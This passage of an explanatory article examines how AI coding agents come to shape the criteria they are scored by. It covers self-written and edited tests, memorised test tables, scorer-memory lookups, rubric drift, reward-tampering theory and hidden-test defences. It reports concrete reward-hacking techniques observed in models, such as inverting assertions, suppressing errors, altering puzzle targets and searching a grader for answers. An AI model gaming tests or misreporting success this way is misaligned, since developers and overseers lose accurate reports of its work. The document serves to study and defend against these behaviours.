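# Keeping an AI policy from writing its own success criteria

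## How an agent can come to set the standard it is scored by

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do next. For each situation, it gives a probability to every possible action. A large language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next stretch of text, which may be an answer, a program or a command to a computer. An *agent* is a policy that works through many such steps, usually with tools, until it finishes a task. Developers train and grade policies with scores, and they automate most of the scoring because they cannot read everything a policy produces. A *criterion* is any standard that decides a score. A *verifier* is whatever applies the criterion to a piece of work. It can be a program, a person or another language model, which is usually called a *judge*.

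The most common criterion for software is the *unit test*, a few lines of code that run one part of a program on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. A unit test for a date parser (a program that turns written dates into a standard form) might give it "3 March 2026" and pass only if it returns 2026-03-03. For the many tasks whose output a program can't check this way, developers use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on agents that keep improving themselves, defines a criterion as one sentence about observable behaviour. A judge reads the record of a run and marks the criterion satisfied, violated or not applicable. The judge in *MetaRubric* (2026) marks each criterion met or not met. Some of those criteria describe undesirable behaviour and carry negative points, so meeting them lowers the score.

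### How training strengthens whatever scored well

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy according to the scores its attempts receive. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) describe one widely used method in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. The policy makes several separate attempts at the same task, and a reward function gives each attempt a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Unit tests are a popular source of reward because they are automatic and give the same result every time, but passing them is only a stand-in for working code, as Rogero points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Because the algorithm has no access to the reason for a high score, training strengthens successful cheating along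 with successful work. The score that training optimises in place of what people want is the *proxy reward*, and *reward hacking* means raising that score without doing what the task was for.

### Three jobs

Scored work involves three jobs: writing the criterion, applying it, and doing the work. Whoever writes the criterion is the *criterion author*. In a school examination, an exam board writes the criterion, a marker applies it, and a pupil does the work. A language model can do any two of these jobs, or all three. If a developer gives only the marking to an independent judge, the policy may still write the rubric, and the judge can then pass bad work even when it applies the rubric correctly.

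*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) varied which model wrote the rubrics (the "Generator") and which applied them (the "Scorer"). Average success was 73.10% when an outside model, Kimi, did both, 71.41% when Kimi wrote and the policy scored, and 72.26% when the policy did both. The 0.84-point gap between Kimi doing both and the policy doing both is within the noise between runs. These results preceded any training in rubric-writing. After training, the policy did both jobs and beat the all-Kimi arrangement by 1.74 points, so combining the jobs does not necessarily worsen the results. For code, *ExecCritic* (2026) instead uses one agent to write tests and another to repair the program, and trains each on its own reward function.

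### Four ways to shape the yardstick

A policy can influence its own criterion by writing it, reading it, editing it, or steering how somebody revises it later.

The plainest way for an agent to set the standard it is scored by is to write it. Coding agents often write tests as they work, a habit that *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) studied using 5,000 runs over 500 software tasks. These tests are only working aids as long as something else decides the score. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed that safeguard in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They had seven language models improve programs that play five Atari games, over ten rounds, and let each model rewrite both the program and its tests. The models' weights stayed fixed. At the end, all 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out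 of 1 on their own models' tests, but 15 of them played worse than the random baseline. GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest scored 1.00 on its tests and 0.0 in the game, where random play scores 68.4.

Guo and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and stress that it does not require deliberate cheating, because tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the program they check. Some of the gap may have arisen more innocently, because the final evaluation changed the games' dynamics in ways that the models could not observe and that a conscientious tester would have struggled to anticipate.

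A policy that can read its tests can make them worthless without changing them, because it can write code that works only for those inputs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Nobody had forbidden that agent to look at the tests. In other cases, the policy searches for information that would help it pass. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a group that evaluates new models, describes models that obtained the answer a grader used to check their work. NIST, the US standards institute, cites agents that searched a code repository's history for information about its future state.

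METR also saw models edit the tests or the scoring code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave its agents an instruction file that lists the usual techniques: inverting an assertion, suppressing errors so that failures go unreported, and changing the test runner's setup so that some tests never run. *EvilGenie* (2025) built an environment in which agents could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Reading and editing can also occur in a single run. In the 517 coding runs that Deshpande and colleagues collected, "test modification" and "test case targeting" overlap more often than any other pair of categories. However, a model generated those runs on request, so they are weak evidence of how often agents combine the two in practice.

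Steering is slower and harder to spot. Some systems rewrite the rubric during training based on the policy's recent attempts. *DRACO* (2026) has a model score each candidate criterion against those attempts and drop any that don't distinguish between them. *When the Critic Falls Behind* likewise calls for criteria on which failing and succeeding runs would get different answers. This is sensible because a criterion that every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, provides no training signal. But it also means the policy's behaviour determines which criteria are kept. Judging by their wording, instructions like these would drop a criterion requiring a safety check if every attempt skipped that check, because the criterion wouldn't distinguish between the attempts. This could happen without any intention on the policy's part.

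### A date parser in numbers

In a hypothetical case, an agent must write a date parser and the tests for it, and it earns 1 if the parser passes and 0 if it fails. (*MONA* (2025) trained a model in a similar arrangement, where it wrote ten unit tests and then the code.) The agent's parser is correct 60% of the time. If the agent writes strict tests, which every correct parser passes and every faulty one fails, its average reward is 0.60. An empty test, which checks nothing, lets every parser pass and raises the average to 1.00.

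Suppose a training group contains five attempts with strict tests, which average a reward of 0.60, and five with empty tests, which average 1.00. The group average is 0.80, so the attempts with empty tests score 0.20 above it and those with strict tests score 0.20 below it on average. The update therefore makes empty tests more likely, even though the parser has not improved. Once every attempt uses an empty test, every reward is 1.00 and no attempt beats the average, so training can no longer improve the parser. This is called *self-collusion*, in which one model writes both the tests and the solutions and makes the tests easy so that its own solutions pass. It can happen without the model planning it, because the update favors attempts that score above the group average.

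More generally, let $p$ be the share of parsers that are correct and $c$ the share of faulty parsers that the tests catch. If correct parsers always pass, the average reward is

$$R = p + (1-p)(1-c).$$

Raising $p$ by one percentage point raises $R$ by $c$ points, while raising $c$ by one point lowers $R$ by $(1-p)$ points. A policy that controls both can therefore raise $R$ by weakening its tests, which also reduces how much it gains from writing a better parser.

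If someone else writes the tests and their suite catches 90% of faulty parsers, the average reward is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64. This is far below the 1.00 from the empty test, but it is more informative, because about 94% of the parsers that pass are correct (0.60 out of 0.64), compared with 60% under the empty test. The agent can also raise its reward by improving, since the average would be 0.82 if 80% of its parsers were correct. But if the agent can read the suite, it can store the suite's dates and answers in a table and get 1.00 again with a program that fails on almost any other date. Having someone else write the tests then achieves nothing, because of *leakage*, which is any route by which a policy learns or alters a criterion that was supposed to be out of its reach.

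A 90% catch rate is generous. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) studied an agent that rewrites its own harness, the code that surrounds the model. The repository's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the rewrites that changed behaviour. A suite the researchers built for the purpose rejected 59.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Leaving false alarms aside, the formula with those catch rates would give the same 60% parser rewards of about 0.90 and 0.76. Harness rewrites differ from date parsers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how much faulty work an ordinary suite can let through.

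Rubrics can have the same problem as empty tests. *When the Critic Falls Behind* rules out criteria of the form "the agent does not do X" because a judge could mark them satisfied for a run in which the agent did nothing.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

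$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although their true values to the owner are 1 and 2. The date parser is a similar case, because an agent with empty tests and a parser that is right half the time scores 1.00, while one with strict tests and a parser that is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and what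 matters is which bad policies training will actually reach.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, counting it only when the optimised policy does worse by the true reward than the base policy. In the date parser example, an agent that switches to empty tests and keeps writing 60% parsers gains 0.40 in reward with no loss in quality. With the original agent as the base, this is not reward hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, but it is under the plainer standard, which requires only a higher score without the work it was supposed to reflect. The plainer standard suits agents that set their own criteria, because much of the harm in those cases is that the work doesn't improve when the score does.

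Neither definition depends on what the policy intended. NIST likewise holds that a solution undermines an evaluation's measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

### Hidden tests and held-out tests

*Visible tests* are tests that the policy can read and run while it works. *Hidden tests* are tests that it cannot see but that still determine its reward or score. *Held-out tests* are used only for auditing and never affect the reward or the choice between solutions. Training pushes the policy towards passing hidden tests even though it never sees them. With the 90% suite, a policy can gain by drifting towards the kinds of faulty parser that the suite misses. A good held-out suite can expose this drift because nothing has pushed the policy towards passing it. Guo and colleagues use both hidden and held-out tests in one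 of their set-ups. A sealed audit decides whether a new version of the program replaces the old one, and a separate evaluation is used only to report results.

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking with held-out tests. Their visible tests check features one at a time, such as the separate commands of a database, and their held-out tests combine the same features. The measure is the difference in pass rates, $\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$. The agents they tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but $\Delta$ stayed above zero. A positive $\Delta$ could also come from an agent that honestly built each part but failed to make the parts work together, so it doesn't prove gaming. The weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with this explanation.

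Usage varies. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) calls tests "hidden" if it uses them only for reporting, which makes them held-out tests in the sense above. In production mode, the system turns any hidden test that fails into a visible one, after which that test can no longer serve as an independent audit.

Researchers disagree about which of the four routes needs closing, and how. The main positions are these:

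- At least one signal that decides acceptance must lie wholly outside the policy's influence, as Guo and colleagues argue.
- Developers should hide the tests, so that the policy has to solve the general problem instead of the listed cases.
- Developers should fix the acceptance criteria before work begins, which is *freezing*, so that the policy cannot bend them to fit what it produced.
- Where the criterion is a rubric or a checklist, a person or model other than the policy should write it.
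- No fixed criterion lasts, so the criteria or the verifier must change along with the policy, which is *co-evolution*; *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, is a source for this view.
- A policy can write its own tests, provided that training gives it a reason to write good ones.
- Authorship can stay where it is if the reward changes, so that the policy earns an overseer's approval for each step and gains nothing at the tests stage from code that passes later, as in *MONA*.

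## The argument for a criterion the policy cannot influence

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent cannot set its own standard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory places the mechanism that gives reward outside the agent's environment, so the agent can raise its reward only by changing the world that the mechanism measures. In practice, the mechanism is a program on a computer or a person reading a screen, and an agent's actions may affect either. AI safety researchers worked out many of the consequences before language models wrote much code. Their results are the theoretical case for the strictest position, that some signal deciding acceptance must be wholly outside the policy's influence.

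### Learning a reward while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn what to maximise while they are already maximising it. The agent takes actions $a$ and receives observations $o$, and after $n$ steps it has a complete history $h_n = a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n$. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a number. A *reward-learning process* $\rho$ is a rule that turns a complete history into beliefs about which reward function is the right one:

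$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

Almost any rule counts as a reward-learning process, including "believe what the user answers" and "believe whatever the test file contains at the end". The agent's objective is to score well on the reward function that the process ends with.

Let $\xi$ be the agent's prior beliefs about which environment $\mu$ it is in, and let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how probable each is after the history $h_n$. The process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history $h_m$, the quantity

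$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In words, nothing the agent does can shift the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. If some choice of policy does shift it, the process is *riggable*. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, illustrates the difference with a tossed coin that decides the reward. Looking at the coin leaves the expected odds at 50–50, but turning it to heads does not.

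*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It requires a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every $R$ and every $h_n$

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

When a learning process is uninfluenceable, the right reward function is a fact about the world, and the agent's actions can only help it discover that fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds for expected reward only if the set of possible environments is large enough.

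### The child who chooses which parent to ask

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. It is easier to score well in banking, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour. The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent, rather than a prior fact, determines which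 career is correct. Finally, if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

Unriggability alone still permits some odd behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is assigned white or black by a coin toss and is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by making the swap, because losing is much easier than winning. This is a reason to require an uninfluenceable criterion, not just an unriggable one.

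### What an agent will give up to rig its reward

In a variant of the earlier example, the child still knows that the parents disagree but receives a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to apply.

| Choice | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Reward the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 | 9 |
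| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both reward functions, but a child who maximises reward still asks the mother, because her answer selects the reward function under which a reward of 9 is available. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy was guaranteed to do better by every reward function in play. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent do it. A riggable process may never produce such a sacrifice with its actual rewards, but only because of the values those rewards have.

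The same agents can also avoid learning. In a small grid world where every step costs 0.1, Armstrong and colleagues placed an agent whose parents would both say "doctor" if asked. Until it asks one of them, the learning process gives the two careers equal probability, so walking straight to the banker's money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by the agent's own objective. Under the doctor reward function, which either parent would have confirmed, that walk is worth −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9. A coding agent would be doing much the same thing if it avoided asking a user whether dates must include time zones because the likely answer is yes.

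These results are about optimal agents, and training may not find the optimum. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether it does in a very simple case. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for 500 rounds on three tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B's reward was its grade for its own work, it reached a reward of about 0.95 on summarisation with an accuracy of about 0.05. When its reward was an outside score, its accuracy was about 0.20. In another condition, the model still graded itself but the outside score set the reward. The reward-driven inflation disappeared, although the grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55.

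"Accuracy" on this task was a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A decent summary can score low on it, so the gap between grade and accuracy overstates the grade inflation. The fall from 0.20 to 0.05 is better evidence, since both figures use the same measure. The damage was not universal, since Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on single-digit arithmetic while inflating its grades.

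### Tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs

A policy that cannot change its criterion may still be able to corrupt the information the criterion uses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *reward function tampering* from *input tampering*. Reward function tampering means inappropriately changing the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. Input tampering means corrupting the information the program receives about the state of the world. For the date parser, replacing strict tests with empty ones is reward function tampering, and feeding the test runner a forged record of the parser's output is input tampering. A parser that consists of a table of memorised test dates involves neither, because it leaves the tests and their inputs intact and exploits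 the fact that a bad program can pass the tests. Everitt and colleagues class this as gaming and leave it outside their analysis.

Their main remedy for reward function tampering is an old proposal of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, which they call current-RF optimisation. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time $t$ and $S_t$ the state of the world. A standard agent planning at time $k$ maximises the first sum below, and a current-RF agent maximises the second:

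$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The current-RF agent differs from the standard agent only in using today's reward function to evaluate every future state. Suppose strict tests are in force and the agent's parsers are correct 60% of the time. The standard agent values a plan to empty the test file and then write the same parser at 1.00. The current-RF agent values that plan at 0.60, the same as writing the parser without touching the file, so it gains nothing from the edit.

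This protects whatever criterion is in force, including a bad one. In the paper's grid world, a user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it only when the agent passes by. A standard agent changes its own settings so that rocks and diamonds are both rewarded, and collects both. A current-RF agent that anticipates how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. A current-RF agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prefer one current-RF agent or the other depending on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger.

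Both designs rest on assumptions that can easily fail in software. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If another program deploys the code whenever its tests pass, editing the tests can change what gets deployed without further action by the agent, so the agent could have a reason to edit them even when it plans by the current criterion. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. A forged record would not change those beliefs if the agent knows it is forged. This approach requires the reward function to interpret the beliefs correctly.

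Locking the file that holds the success criteria prevents an agent from rewriting them only while the lock holds. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences, so they want designs that remove the incentive to tamper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, without such a design, the optimal agent rewires its reward whenever it can if the rewired reward exceeds every genuine one.

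### Four cases

A thought experiment from Armstrong and colleagues can be used to classify most practical arrangements. If an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable. If it must instead maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself.

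*Self-written tests* leave the criterion open while the agent works. If the agent writes strict tests, the process ends with the reward function "score 1 only if the parser is right", and if it writes empty tests, with "score 1 always". The expected reward function depends on the policy, so the process is riggable. However, the same set-up can also be described as one fixed reward function, "score 1 if whatever is in the file passes", which nobody can rig. Whether the process counts as riggable therefore depends on whether the designer treats the file's contents as the criterion, and the mathematics doesn't settle that choice.

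A frozen test file that somebody else wrote is uninfluenceable as long as it stays locked. Its contents are a fact about the environment, and running the tests only reveals that fact. This is true even if the agent reads the whole file and memorises every date in it. The definitions therefore cover three of the ways a policy can shape its success criterion (writing it, editing it and steering its revision), but they don't cover reading it. If the policy wrote the file before the freeze, the process is riggable from the start, because the freeze only preserves what the policy chose.

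A rubric revised after watching the policy is riggable if different behaviour would have led to a different rubric. For example, the reviser might drop a safety check because every attempt skipped it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

Whether training rewards a policy for making its rubric easier depends on how attempts are scored. If each update scores attempts only by the rubric in force at the time, no attempt earns credit for the easier rubric that follows it. This resembles current-RF (reward function) optimisation. But if one run spans several revisions and the policy collects reward after each, it has an incentive to make the rubric easier.

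The process is riggable if the policy can persuade a person and that person's judgement afterwards sets the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one has a reward of −100 by his original standards, and each later one has a reward of +100 by his new standards. Over more than two steps, the optimal policy is therefore to convert him and keep showing him more. The same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would welcome, so the reward structure alone is not enough to identify this as manipulation.

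Armstrong and colleagues propose repairing any riggable process by having the agent maximise the reward function the process would have produced if nobody had switched the agent on. More generally, the criterion is the one that would have resulted if some fixed, harmless policy had acted instead. For a revised rubric, this means the rubric the reviser would have written after watching that reference policy. This stops the agent from steering the criterion, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the reference policy. If a reviser adds a criterion because the current policy has found a new exploit, and the reference policy would never have found it, the new criterion doesn't count.

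### A criterion beyond influence can still be wrong

A policy cannot influence a test file that an outsider wrote and locked, but if the file is empty, every parser scores 1.00 on it. The theorems do not exclude such a file, because they concern how the reward function is chosen, not whether it is good. Everitt and colleagues say that their own designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

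A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a fixed reward function that counts how often the human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter concludes that this mathematical approach is probably a dead end unless it separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. That seems too harsh for criteria based on test files, which have no state of mind to manipulate, but it is a fair warning about criteria based on human approval.

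Fixing a criterion early can also preserve a mistake. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system records his preferences, the optimal policy for satisfying those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences, past, present or future, should count. All eight either permitted undesirable influence or were so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

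## Hiding the tests from the policy

A policy that cannot edit a locked test file can still read it and memorise the answers, so developers hide the tests. For example, an agent writing a date parser without seeing the test dates has to make it work on dates in general. This method doesn't depend on the policy's good behaviour or require the developer to predict how the policy might cheat.

### From the split to the final grade

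The full procedure has four steps:

1. The developer divides the tests into visible ones, which the agent can run while it works, and hidden ones. *EvilGenie* sets aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and does not tell the agent about them.
2. The hidden tests stay outside the environment in which the agent works. *EvilGenie* writes them to a file only after the agent has finished.
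3. When the agent stops, the grader restores the original version of every file that the agent was not supposed to change.
4. The grader copies the agent's solution into a fresh environment and runs the tests there.

(*EvilGenie* uses its reserved tests only to detect cheating, which makes them held-out tests, but the mechanics are the same.)

The fresh environment matters because the agent's code can find the answers in a scoring program that runs alongside it. METR describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code that searched the scorer's memory for the correct result and returned it.

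Restoring the test files alone is not enough either. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One holds the source numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test. A model with 3 billion parameters, asked to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, failed, changed the target to 175, and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. It left the test file alone, so restoring that file would have changed nothing. A grader avoids this by taking only the expression from the agent and supplying the numbers, the target and the test itself.

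The number of hidden tests determines what they can catch. If a program gives the wrong answer on a share $q$ of inputs, and the developer draws $n$ hidden tests at random from those inputs, the program passes all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

Hidden tests are much better at catching memorisation than rare faults. A table of memorised dates is wrong on almost every new date, so even two or three hidden tests will usually expose it. But a parser that is wrong on 5% of dates passes ten hidden tests about 60% of the time.

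### Cheating with and without access to the tests

The most direct comparison comes from *ImpossibleBench*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks that no agent could pass honestly. They altered the tests to contradict the written task, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that an agent had broken its instructions. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks built this way from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. It passed 54% when the tests also contradicted each other.

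Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero. This follows partly from the design, because an agent that can't see an incorrect test can't know which wrong answer it requires. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that wrote solutions general enough to satisfy unexpected tests. The result is good evidence that hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not that it makes agents less inclined to cheat.

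Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. One likely reason is that tests often specify details that the written task leaves open, so a reasonable solution can fail a hidden test without the agent finding out why. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, which was the Claude models' main form of cheating. Agents could still write special cases for the inputs they had read, or return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where feasible.

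METR also found more reward hacking on tasks where the model could see the scorer. An early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. METR suggests that seeing the scorer made it easier to bypass and may also have put the idea into the model's context. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and they used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. METR also used different methods to detect cheating. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high-scoring runs, then every run in the task families where it had found cheating, while on HCAST it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs. An unknown part of the 43-fold difference is therefore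 not due to the visible scorer.

An easier alternative is to show the agent the tests and tell it not to exploit them. On impossible versions of programming-contest problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any flawed test. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, replacing a loose prompt with a strict one reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. METR tried several instructions on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each. According to Rogero's table, o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. The difference is three runs, so the instruction may not have increased cheating, but it clearly didn't stop it.

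When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An advantage of hidden tests is that they don't rely on the model responding well to an instruction.

### The economics of an unseen examination

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when an employer gains by keeping a worker uncertain about how it will weigh different parts of the job. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study a whole field if they could not know which part the test would cover.

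In their model a worker divides effort between two tasks. One task is easier for him, and only he knows which. If it is task 1, his efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$ cost him

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2,$$

where $\lambda > 1$ measures how much harder he finds task 2. The employer wants both tasks done and gets a benefit of

$$\frac{\delta\, e_{\min} + e_{\max}}{\delta + 1},$$

where $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$ are the smaller and larger efforts. A large $\delta$ means that the neglected task matters most. For a date parser, the tasks might be handling ordinary dates and handling time zones.

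Take $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\delta = 3$, and ignore errors in measuring performance. If the employer openly pays 0.4 per unit of effort on either task, the worker does 0.4 units of the easy task and none of the hard one. The employer's benefit is 0.10. Now suppose the employer commits to a coin toss that will decide which task it pays for, at 1 per unit, with nothing for the other. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of each, to avoid being left with little pay. With $r$ for his degree of risk aversion and $\beta$ for the rate of pay, and as long as he does some of both tasks, he chooses efforts such that

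$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}.$$

With $r = 4$, he does about 0.22 units of the easy task and 0.12 of the hard one. His cost of effort is the same as before, but the employer's benefit rises to about 0.145. The employer must pay him only about 0.005 to compensate for the uncertainty in his pay.

Ederer and colleagues prove that openness is better if the worker has no private information about which task he finds easier, if his risk aversion is too weak to make him do both tasks, or if the employer cares too little about balance. The condition on risk aversion makes the result hard to apply to AI, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which corresponds to a worker with no risk aversion. Under the coin toss, each task pays 0.5 per unit on average, so such a worker goes back to doing only the easy one. By this argument, keeping a rubric's weights secret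 would not make a policy attend to every item.

The model also restricts the employer to simple pay rules that add up performance on the two tasks. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated open contract could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, but they exclude such contracts because people find them hard to understand. That problem doesn't arise in training a policy, so a developer can openly base the reward on the lower of two scores, which gives the policy a reason to improve both.

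These objections do less to weaken the argument for hiding test *contents*. A developer can test only a small sample of possible dates, and a policy that knows the sample can prepare for only those dates. An earlier model by Edward Lazear, which Ederer and colleagues mention, is closer to this case. In it, an examiner can test only a limited number of topics, and secrecy sometimes improves incentives. Hiding the contents can work even if the policy isn't risk-averse, because memorising the visible dates earns it nothing on the hidden ones.

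### High visible scores can conceal broken programs

SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures how much a developer would miss by relying on visible tests. It has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The held-out tests combine features that the visible ones check one at a time, and a reference program passes both sets. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap $\Delta$ of 38 points.

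Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, so only the held-out scores distinguished them. Claude Code's average gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for choosing which version of a program to develop further.

The worst gaps were larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). Some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into parts.

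The gap typically stayed above zero throughout longer searches, and the worst cases often got worse as the agents continued. An earlier study by the same group, on programs for graphics chips, found something similar. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself, and the private evaluation measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but none on the private one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of those programs may have been legitimate improvements to a part that had little effect on total training time.

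Adding visible tests of features in combination had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on an SQL database but rose by 25 points on a C compiler.

The best argument for hidden tests in these results is that they can improve the choice between finished programs. On the compiler task, one search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Because the search chose programs by visible score, it then replaced the compiler with the table of memorised outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. If the search had also used some of the held-out tests, it would have kept the real compiler, but the developer would then have needed a fresh set for auditing.

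### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat a positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the specification already requires features to work together, so an honest program should pass both sets of tests. But an honest agent can also fail at this, and several of their own examples have very different causes:

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap (points) | Cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
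| Memorised C "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 | Looks up stored answers |
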